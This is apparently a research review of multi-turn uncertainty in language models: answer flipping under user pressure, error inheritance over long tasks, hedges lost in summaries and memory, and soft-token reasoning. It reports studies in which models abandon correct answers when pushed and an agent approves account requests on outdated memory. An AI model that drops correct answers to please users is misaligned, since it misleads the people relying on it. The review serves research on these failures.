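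Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. Deference alone doesn't fully explain the results, because a deferential model should also overreact to agreement, and the models responded to agreement roughly as they should.

### When the objection is the model's own

A model's trust in its own words can also push it away from its first answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option, without saying that a user disagreed.

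Qwen3.5 35B abandoned its correct answers least often, in 17.5% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B most often, in 97.3%. GPT-5.1 did so in 23.4%. The researchers then repeated the test with a note that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%.

Only the note differed between the two versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of calling text the model's own. The bias therefore doesn't always protect the first answer, and can favour other text labelled as the model's own. Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes and challenged only correct answers, so the test doesn't show whether a model's own arguments would help it correct a mistake.

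### Asking a model to think again

A user who writes "Think again" gives the model no new facts, but the request may suggest that the answer was wrong. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues asked two models about 3,000 mathematics questions and followed each with the same short prompt nine times. The table compares first-turn accuracy with accuracy on the worst later turn.

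| Repeated prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 40.7% → 30.1% | 30.3% → 24.6% |
| "Are you sure?" | 41.4% → 36.4% | 31.6% → 26.8% |
| "You are wrong" | 41.0% → 29.1% | 31.5% → 19.1% |

Choosing the worst turn exaggerates the decline a little. In a control experiment, the researchers repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini without a follow-up prompt, and its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. So the pressure in the prompts seems to have caused most of the decline.

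He, Ramachandran and colleagues found that a simple model of switching predicts accuracy over many turns fairly well. It needs only the chance that a right answer becomes wrong and the chance that a wrong one becomes right:

long-run accuracy = P(wrong → right) / (P(right → wrong) + P(wrong → right))

If each "Think again" prompt makes 10% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, accuracy eventually settles at 0.05/0.15, or 33%. A model that starts at 41% therefore gets worse, and one that starts at 10% gets better. This could explain why GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose from about 10% to about 12% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Switching at random among the options can also raise accuracy if it starts below chance, so a gain after "Think again" doesn't prove the model has reasoned better.

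### Errors that survive a fresh start

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of a user's attitude from the effect of any answer the user supplies. In follow-up messages, the user asked the model to answer again, agreed with it, told it that it was wrong, or named a particular answer. Naming the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Saying "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative made answers less stable but didn't direct the model to a better one.

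Tran then tested 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B had kept when asked once to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn fixed two of them, and asking the question in a new conversation fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording.

Choice-supportive bias can't be the main reason these errors persisted, because the model still answered wrongly in a new conversation, where its earlier answer was not in the transcript. But the sample included only stubborn errors, since each had already persisted when the question was repeated. The bias probably matters more for close calls such as Halme's birth year, where a new conversation could easily produce a different answer.

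### Calibration after persuasion

Researchers can check whether confidence stays reliable over a conversation by calculating calibration error separately for each turn. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, call this ECE@T, where T is the turn number. They asked Llama 3.1 8B a question, then sent a message designed to persuade it to change its answer. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

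On three sets of questions, the persuasive message raised calibration error by about 10 to 20 percentage points, including from 6.4% to 26.4% on trivia questions. Far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Among conversations in which confidence rose, an average of 23.7% had gone from right to wrong, so confidence was a poor warning sign.

These results can't show how much of the damage comes from the model's earlier answer and how much from user pressure, because no version of the experiment hides the first answer. Copying may also contribute. When Tran supplied an answer, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B usually repeated it word for word, so a high token probability may reflect only that the user has already written those words.

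Other measures of confidence respond differently to pressure. When a user talked Qwen2.5 7B out of a correct answer by naming a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the model gave the new answer even though it rated it as much less likely to be true than its original one. A system could detect this drop by recording P(True), but not from the text alone.

In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer while its stated confidence stayed about the same. No model's average stated confidence changed by more than 0.079 in any test condition.

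### MTCal and ConfChat

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose two remedies. One, MTCal, is a small neural network that estimates confidence from the average of the language model's last-layer hidden states, without changing the language model itself. The researchers group the answers from each turn by token-level confidence, calculate each group's accuracy, and train the network to predict it. For example, if second-turn answers with token-level confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are right only 40% of the time, the network's target for them is 0.4.

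On trivia questions, MTCal reduced Llama's second-turn calibration error from 26.4% to 2.3%. A version trained on all turns pooled lowered it only to 21.3%, which suggests that calculating accuracy separately for each turn helps. The overall Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so MTCal may mostly have corrected the general level of confidence.

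MTCal worked nearly as well on new sets of questions. But the conversations in the study drew on one collection of persuasive messages, so the network may have learned that answers given under persuasion are often wrong. It might then underestimate the chance that an answer is correct after a user's helpful correction. MTCal also requires access to hidden states, which many commercial models don't provide, and it gives only one score for a whole response.

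ConfChat uses MTCal's estimates to choose tokens. For each of the most likely candidates, it calculates

score = λ × p + (1 − λ) × c

where p is the token's probability, c is the confidence from MTCal, and λ sets the balance between them. On later turns, it adds the candidate's score from the first turn to its score from the current one.

Suppose λ is 0.5, and on the first turn "Turku" has a probability and a confidence of 0.6, while "Helsinki" has 0.4 for both. The user then objects. The probability of "Turku" falls to 0.3 and that of "Helsinki" rises to 0.7, but MTCal's confidence estimates don't change. The new scores are 0.45 for "Turku" and 0.55 for "Helsinki", so "Helsinki" would win on the current turn alone. Adding the first-turn scores gives totals of 1.05 and 0.95, so ConfChat keeps "Turku".

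This recovers some of the information that ordinary sampling discards, because the rejected candidates from the first turn keep their scores. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points and kept accuracy fairly stable under persuasion. It is slower than normal generation because it estimates confidence for every candidate at every step. It could also make a wrong first answer harder to correct, and the tests used persuasion rather than reliable new facts from users.

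### Hints and placebo hints

Confidence should sometimes change from turn to turn. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which each turn adds a useful clue. In one game, a model has to name a city. It learns that the city is in Asia, then that it is inland, then that it has a tropical climate, and so on until only Bogor in Indonesia fits. The transcripts of these games contain the clues but not the model's earlier guesses, so the results concern new information rather than trust in an earlier answer.

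The games vary in length, so the researchers divided them into B stages according to the share of clues the model had seen. They then averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence over the stages:

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy − confidence|

Most confidence measures did badly. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B had an error of 0.80 with P(True), mainly because it assigned high confidence to guesses that were usually wrong.

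Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead propose P(Sufficient), the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether the clues so far are enough to establish that its answer is the only correct one. After two clues, a model might guess Bogor and happen to be right, but P(Sufficient) should be low because many other inland cities in Asia would still fit. P(Sufficient) reduced Llama's error in the city game to 0.05. On quiz questions that had only one possible answer from the start, agreement among samples was often better calibrated than P(Sufficient).

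The researchers also checked whether confidence rose because of the clues or only because the conversation got longer. They replaced a clue with a placebo hint, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". In the city game, the placebo raised P(True) from 0.74 to 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.52 to 0.67 in Qwen2.5 72B, although it contained no information about the city.

P(Sufficient) often fell after a placebo. In Llama 3.1 70B, a placebo lowered it from 0.14 to 0.03, while a real clue raised it to 0.28. Zhang, Yang and colleagues count this fall as a strength, but a placebo doesn't change the evidence, so an ideal measure wouldn't change either. In Qwen2.5 72B, a placebo lowered P(Sufficient) from 0.65 to 0.53 and a real clue lowered it to 0.52, so it didn't distinguish between them in that model.

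## What happens to a guess over long tasks and handovers?

People often give an assistant a task piece by piece, and the model may fill in the missing details with guesses. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026) measured how much performance suffers. They split complete task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn.

In one example, the user asks how much profit Josh made on a house. Over the next few turns, the user adds that Josh paid $80,000, that he spent $50,000 on repairs and that the house's value rose by 150%. If the user mentions the repairs last, a model that answers too early will treat their cost as zero and give a profit of $120,000 instead of the correct $70,000.

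The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and school mathematics. Scores were 39% lower on average when the user revealed the instruction in pieces over several turns than when the model received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4 to 68.1 out of 100 on coding and from 90.2 to 64.3 on mathematics. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. The drop occurred even though the scoring favoured the gradual version by counting the best answer a model gave at any turn.

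Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each instruction ten times and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. This gap averaged about 50 points in the gradual conversations, more than double the gap for complete instructions. The 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. Setting the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points for complete instructions. In gradual conversations, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Models aren't perfectly repeatable at that setting, and Laban and colleagues point out that one different token in an early turn can change everything after it.

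### Do early assumptions cause the drop?

On coding and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suspect that early answers contain wrong assumptions, which the model then fails to drop. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the instructions were given gradually than when they were given all at once, as would be expected if parts of earlier attempts remained. But the timing result is only a correlation, and models may answer early more often when the instructions are confusing for other reasons.

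GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks are stronger evidence:

| How the user gave the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with a full list at the end | 76.6 |

The list at the end gives the model the same information as the single message, but the earlier conversation is still in the transcript and the score is 14 points lower. Something in that conversation therefore lowers the score, but it could be the user's scattered messages or the model's own answers.

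In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the model's own earlier replies. They first repeated the main experiment on five models at temperature 0. When the instructions came gradually, the average score fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3 14B. They then replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again.

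This raised scores by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average drop. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies worked equally well on a smaller sample, so the benefit didn't come from a shorter transcript. On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of failures became successes, but 15% of successes became failures. Removing the replies helped most when the model had to call software functions (+22.3 points), but it lowered coding scores by 13.3 points, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful even with mistakes. It also lowered DeepSeek's scores by 14.9 points. The model's earlier answers can clearly cause failures, but they don't seem to explain most of the average drop.

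Laban's team retested newer models, from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training can reduce the drop further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back while details were missing, then answer as they would have if given the complete instruction, which largely closed the gap.

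Models could also avoid committing to one guess by giving a separate answer for each possible value of a missing detail, but they rarely do. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with retrieved documents. Models attempted an answer in 44.2% of turns and asked for clarification in 40.7%. Conditional answers, refusals, lists of questions and missing replies together made up 6.1%.

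### Inheriting an error and making new ones

An early mistake can affect a long task in two ways. One is that later steps inherit the wrong value, even if the model makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model is keeping a running total that should be 40, but it writes 50. The next three numbers are 7, −12 and 5. If the model adds them correctly, it writes 57, 45 and 50, when the correct totals are 47, 35 and 40.

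Errors in the transcript may also make the model more likely to make mistakes in later additions. Suppose its chance of a new mistake is 2% per turn when the transcript is clean and 10% when it contains errors. Its chance of completing the next 20 additions without a new mistake is then 67% if the transcript starts clean and 12% if it already contains errors. This is an example of self-conditioning, the effect of a model's earlier output on what it writes next.

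*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects with a task of this kind. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to the running total. The researchers count an addition as correct if it follows from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error doesn't lower the score.

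Nearly all the models did the first addition almost perfectly. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance of having made no errors would not fall below 50% until turn 69 (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). Accuracy on individual additions also fell as the task went on.

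To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so a long transcript lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

Length affected larger models less. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. They still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes, and that larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

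The researchers also read descriptions of failures on three tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. These are rough estimates, and an agent that follows its own bad plan may only be inheriting an error rather than self-conditioning.

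### Reasoning, self-checks and shorter histories

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern. It may also help that the software deletes their reasoning after each turn, so they start the next turn without it.

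Telling models to check their earlier total was less effective. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window (the maximum amount of text they can read), and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Shortening the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B went longer without an error when its history contained only the most recent turns, and the shortest histories gave the best results. This suits a running total because each update depends only on the latest total, but many real tasks depend on details from much earlier. Shortening the history also can't correct an inherited error, because the latest total has to stay in the transcript even if it is wrong.

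### A counter that follows its own mistake

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows inheritance in near isolation. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning turned off, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered each reply by adding one to the previous number. It never miscounted in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 replies.

Serval then repeated the test but raised one number in the model's history by 10. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. With a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 returned to the right number within two steps.

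Adding irrelevant text before every record also disrupted the counting. In another set of 20 runs, each lasting 200 steps, Serval tested whether a reminder could prevent this, and compared it with neutral text containing the same number of tokens:

| Text added before each record | Runs with a counting error | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and neutral text | 19 of 20 | 43% |
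| Irrelevant text and the true count | 0 of 20 | 0% |

Length can't explain why the reminder worked and the neutral text didn't, though the reminder's wording may have helped as well as the count it gave. The test software supplied the true count, and an agent working on a real task may have no such source. With a single reminder after the first error, only four of the 15 runs that needed one stayed correct to the end.

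Some errors appeared late in the task without any earlier mistake to imitate. The model also had to spot repeated records, and Serval counted its errors in spotting them only while the run was otherwise error-free. On one of two computers, the model made three of these errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and five in 385 steps afterwards. The other computer gave similar numbers. The counts are small, and some late repeats were harder to spot because the original record was much further back.

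### Summaries

When a transcript gets too long, agent software often replaces the older part with a summary. Suppose a model finds two web pages that disagree about Halme's birth year and writes "probably 1961, though one page gives 1962". If the summary contains only "born in 1961", it leaves out the hedge, the other year and the reason for doubting 1961.

Language models often make text sound more certain when they rewrite it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3 8B turned a tentative reading of a medical scan into a definite diagnosis. Most of the models in the study tended to increase certainty. In scientific texts, most of the change happened in the first rewrite, while in medical texts the changes added up over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite kept 80% of the remaining hedges, for example, about 41% would be left after four rewrites.

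Conversational hedges may also be lost more easily than formal ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions. Shortening tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal ones became somewhat more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. This could be a particular problem for chat transcripts, where doubt often appears in casual phrases such as "I think".

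Rewriting seems to do more damage than shortening. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which summarising tools kept on average only 17% of the limits users set for an agent. Extracting those limits in a separate step preserved most of them. In another test on software bugs, replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising and cost less. Neither test measured the loss of hedges, but a hedge is also a small qualification that is easy to lose in a rewrite.

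Losing information doesn't always make a model confidently wrong. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs and compressed them into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. When they asked about 20 of the facts, Claude answered 40% correctly and reported that the other 60% were missing. A model can notice that a whole fact is missing, but "probably born in 1961" still looks complete after it loses the "probably".

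### Saved memory

Some memory software carries information between conversations by having a language model extract facts and store them as short statements. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, with a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. In all ten trials, both products stored her new role as a plain fact, without the tentative wording. In Kwon's example from mem0, the record also omitted that the claim came from a user's remark.

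Kwon also tested remarks that were true at first but later became outdated. In this test, Alice lost her administrator role in a conversation that the memory software was never given. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to approve or deny 16 requests to use her account. It wrongly approved 69% with mem0 as the memory software and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came in the same conversation as the original remark, both products updated the record and the agent approved none.

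To see whether wording affects such decisions, Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models. With "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly approved 81% of requests. With "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models approved none, Llama 3.1 70B approved 24%, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 72B approved 40%. Some hedges had much less effect, and most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement.

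Storing the original words helped most models, but not all. When the memory kept each message verbatim and the prompt labelled it unverified, four models approved at most 6% of requests, while Qwen2.5 72B still approved 72%. Kwon used small, constructed scenarios, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in real products. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a related problem in a wider range of systems. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the memory kept a claim but lost the source's restrictions on how to use it.

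### Discarded reasoning

Some systems delete a model's reasoning before the next turn. A model might compare 1961 with 1962, find no good evidence for either and answer "1961". In the next turn, the transcript contains the year but not the alternatives, the hedges or any note that the choice was arbitrary.

In Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, a model's stated confidence became less accurate without the alternatives, which suggests that losing them matters. But the experiment took place within a single turn, and a model that reasons again in the next turn may arrive at the same doubt again.

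Deleting the reasoning could also have benefits. Sinha and colleagues list it as one possible reason why the Qwen3 reasoning models didn't imitate their earlier mistakes, although they didn't test it separately from the effect of training. But models that hadn't learned to reason afresh at every turn stopped reasoning altogether once their earlier reasoning was deleted. To measure how much doubt is lost, researchers could ask a model how sure it is of its previous answer, once with the old reasoning in the transcript and once without.

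### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task among several models, which send each other text. The receiving agent sees "1961" but not the probability of 0.40.

*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the missing probabilities contain anything useful. One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for an essay's strengths and another for its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then rated the quality of each argument. The researchers recorded each agent's token probabilities, which the other agent never saw.

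On two sets of essays, the best probability measure correlated at 0.38 and 0.32 with the overall rating of supportive arguments, and at about 0.2 with that of critical ones. Serious failures, such as invented evidence, were easier to detect in the supportive arguments (AUROC 0.85 and 0.76). These figures are probably a little high because Keramati and colleagues chose the best of many measures after seeing the results. Still, the agents' messages left out information that could have helped a reader decide which arguments to trust. Keramati and colleagues didn't measure whether agents also drop hedges when they repeat each other's claims.

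Repetition can also make a guess look better supported. If a research agent sends "1961" to a writer and a fact-checker, and both repeat it without looking it up, a fourth agent sees three matching statements that all come from a single draw. Running the research agent three separate times would be more informative, because all three runs would give 1961 only 6.4% of the time (0.40³).

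## Can a model pass on the whole distribution instead of one word?

While the model is reasoning, the software could feed the probabilities of all three years into the next step instead of picking "1961" and discarding the rest. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with existing models and no further training.

### How soft tokens work

A model doesn't read tokens as text. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and computes its hidden states from there. If ordinary sampling picks 1961, the next input is the embedding of "1961". Soft Thinking instead adds up the embeddings of the candidates, each multiplied by its probability:

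next input = 0.40 × e(1961) + 0.35 × e(1962) + 0.25 × e(1963)

The result, called a soft token, is a list of numbers the same length as an ordinary embedding, so the model needs no changes to process it. The model then computes a new distribution, the software mixes the embeddings again, and this repeats until the most likely token is the marker that ends the reasoning. The software then goes back to ordinary sampling, and the model writes its answer in words.

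Zhang and colleagues removed unlikely tokens before forming the mixture, and got their best results when they kept only the top 10 or 15.

Models never see such mixtures in training, and a long run of them can make a model repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. The software therefore ends the reasoning early if entropy stays low for a set number of steps. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 83.3% with this rule and 73.3% without it.

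### An approximate sum over reasoning paths

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single run with soft tokens approximates the sum over all reasoning paths that gives a model's overall confidence in an answer. For the first reasoning token, t, the exact sum and the approximation are

Σ P(t | x) × P(y | x, t) ≈ P(y | x, soft token)

where x is the question and y is an answer. The left side runs the model once for each possible token and averages the results. The right side averages the tokens first and runs the model once. Repeating the step for every later token replaces the whole tree of paths with one sequence of soft tokens.

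The two sides are equal if the model's output changes in proportion to the weights in the mixture. Suppose the model next has to work out Halme's age in 1985. If it met this condition, it would give 24 a probability of 0.40, 23 a probability of 0.35 and 22 a probability of 0.25. But a neural network is not linear, so it might give 24 nearly all the probability, or produce an age that fits none of the three years.

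Two soft tokens in a row also don't record which values belong together. The year mixture and the age mixture would each have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but nothing in the weights links 1961 to 24. If a later step treated the two mixtures as independent, it would give matching pairs a total probability of 34.5%, although every path contains a matching pair. The model's hidden states might preserve the link, but the approximation doesn't guarantee it.

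Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, shows that the approximation can fail even if every layer handles mixtures perfectly. The distortion comes from softmax, the last step. If its input is a weighted average of two sets of scores, the resulting probabilities are proportional to a weighted geometric mean, not an ordinary average:

q(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w × q_B(y)^(1−w)

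Here q_A and q_B are the distributions that would follow tokens A and B, and w is the weight on A. Suppose a model gives Turku a probability of 0.6 and Helsinki 0.4. After "Turku" it gives a Turku school a probability of 0.98 and a Helsinki school 0.02, and after "Helsinki" the reverse. The exact sum gives the Turku school 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, which is about 60%. The geometric mean gives it 69%. If 69% becomes the weight on Turku for the next step, and the same conditional probabilities apply at each step, Turku's share rises to 81%, 92%, 96% and then 97% without any new evidence.

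The opposite can happen when the two options lead to similar text. If each city's own school has a probability of only 0.6, the initial 60% falls to 52% after one step and to about 50% after two. A model that began 90% sure of Turku would also end up close to 50%, so the mixture no longer shows how sure it was. By Backour's formula, the boundary between the two outcomes in a symmetric case like this is a school probability of about 0.88.

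Backour measured this feedback in two small 2026 models, Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E4B, and found that the leading option usually took over. Raising the temperature of the feedback far enough made different mixtures indistinguishable instead.

### Which part of the mixture does the model follow?

Backour also tested mixtures directly, by asking the model to name the colour of a soft token that was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". Across six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the model put 99.5% of the probability on the colour of the main word, compared with the 50% expected if it averaged over the three words.

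Larger models preserved mixtures less well. A score of 1 means that the hidden state matches the requested weights exactly, and 0 means that it jumps from one option to the other at the halfway point. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 0.63 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.13. Untrained copies of the larger network averaged 0.61, so most of the loss came from training. The test used artificial mixtures in a short question, and a model might treat a soft token differently in the middle of its own reasoning.

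Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, recorded nearly a million steps of soft reasoning by QwQ-32B. At selected steps, they compared the model's next prediction after the mixture of tokens with its predictions after the most likely token alone and after the second most likely alone. The prediction after the mixture was usually almost the same as the one after the most likely token, and often completely different from the one after the second most likely.

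They also built mixtures, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, of two tokens that led to different continuations, then converted the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers. After that, the continuation of the 0.6 token grew stronger and the other faded. In Halme's case, this would mean that the model briefly processes both 1961 and 1962, then continues much as if it had read 1961.

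Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) report in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that there is often little uncertainty to preserve. The mixing weights in QwQ-32B's soft tokens had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, compared with 1.08 for the three years in the Halme example. Where entropy was high, the model was mostly choosing between prepositions or punctuation marks, which is not uncertainty about a fact.

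### Accuracy, length and added noise

Zhang and colleagues reported that soft tokens made reasoning shorter and more accurate. On four sets of mathematics and science questions, QwQ-32B's average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and its correct solutions were 11.6% shorter. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, and its correct solutions were 22.4% shorter. Accuracy gains on programming tasks were under one point.

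Wu and colleagues used the same software on eight sets of questions and got worse results than with ordinary sampling. Average scores were:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Part of the disagreement may come from tuning, since Zhang and colleagues reported the best of several settings for the early-stopping rule. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores to a feedback loop in which the model follows the most likely token in each mixture, so the reasoning comes to resemble greedy decoding.

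The last column shows their remedy, which adds random noise to the weights before mixing:

wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Each gᵢ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape, and τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose the noise for 1961, 1962 and 1963 is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5, the value Wu and colleagues chose. The weights become 0.23, 0.70 and 0.07, so 1962 now makes up most of the mixture.

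With this noise, each year gets the largest weight exactly as often as ordinary sampling would pick it, which is 40% of runs for 1961, 35% for 1962 and 25% for 1963. The remedy therefore brings back the random draw that soft tokens were supposed to avoid. The other years stay in the mixture, but the weights no longer match the model's probabilities. The 0.70 on 1962, for example, is not the model's confidence in that year, which was 0.35.

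### Training models to use soft tokens

A model might learn to use mixtures if it were trained with them. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a problem several times and training favours the more successful attempts. Ordinary soft tokens give the same reasoning on every attempt, so the method adds Gumbel noise to make the attempts differ.

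They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared them with versions trained on ordinary tokens. Across five sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was only 0.13 percentage points higher. Pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, was 2.19 points higher.

Zheng and colleagues also found mixtures in which both "Yeah" and "No" had high weights. They interpret these as a sign that the model was keeping several lines of reasoning open, but the weights don't show that it went on to use both. They set τ to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight in most mixtures on one word. With the noise from the Halme example, 1962 would have more than 99% of the weight. When they raised τ to 0.25, training collapsed.

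*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) let the model learn its own set of 12,000 to 25,000 building blocks for soft tokens, so its reasoning no longer had to be a mixture of vocabulary words. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, single attempts were less accurate on average than with SofT-GRPO (57.3% compared with 61.4%), but they differed more from one another, and at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 86.2% of problems (Pass@32), compared with 85.2% for SofT-GRPO.

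A higher Pass@32 suggests more variety between runs, but it doesn't show that any one run contains a record of the alternatives. Someone who sees only one answer doesn't benefit from the variety.

### Drawing several tokens at once

One method, Mixture of Inputs, proposed by Zhuang and colleagues, samples a token in the usual way but feeds back a blend of that token and the distribution it came from. If the sampled token is 1961, the other years keep some weight in the next input.

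*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws several tokens independently and merges their embeddings. If three draws give 1961, 1961 and 1962, a simple average of the embeddings is two-thirds 1961 and one-third 1962. All three draws would agree only 12% of the time for Halme, but 97% of the time for the famous musician, whose birth year the model gives a probability of 0.99. The merged token therefore tends to combine different answers when the model is unsure but not when it is confident, although three draws only roughly approximate the distribution.

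After reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues' method had the highest single-attempt accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. On one set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.7%, compared with 44.7% after the same training with ordinary tokens. But the researchers limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which is very short for these models. Before any extra training, the same model scored 15.7% on AIME 2024 in their tests and 55.7% in tests by Zheng and colleagues, who allowed 32,768 tokens. The method produces shorter reasoning, so some of its advantage may come from finishing before the limit.

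### Reasoning in hidden states

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", feeds the last layer's hidden state back as the next input while it reasons, without using token probabilities. In principle, this state can contain more than the next-token distribution does, including some of the information that produced that distribution. The method requires training. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same loop on QwQ-32B without that training, the model got every problem wrong.

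Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether Coconut models keep several options open. They used puzzles with made-up categories, such as "every dax is a wug", in which the model has to follow a chain of categories to the right answer. A GPT-2 model pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on Coconut reasoning scored 99.0% both with and without its hidden reasoning steps, because it had learned to find the answer directly from the question.

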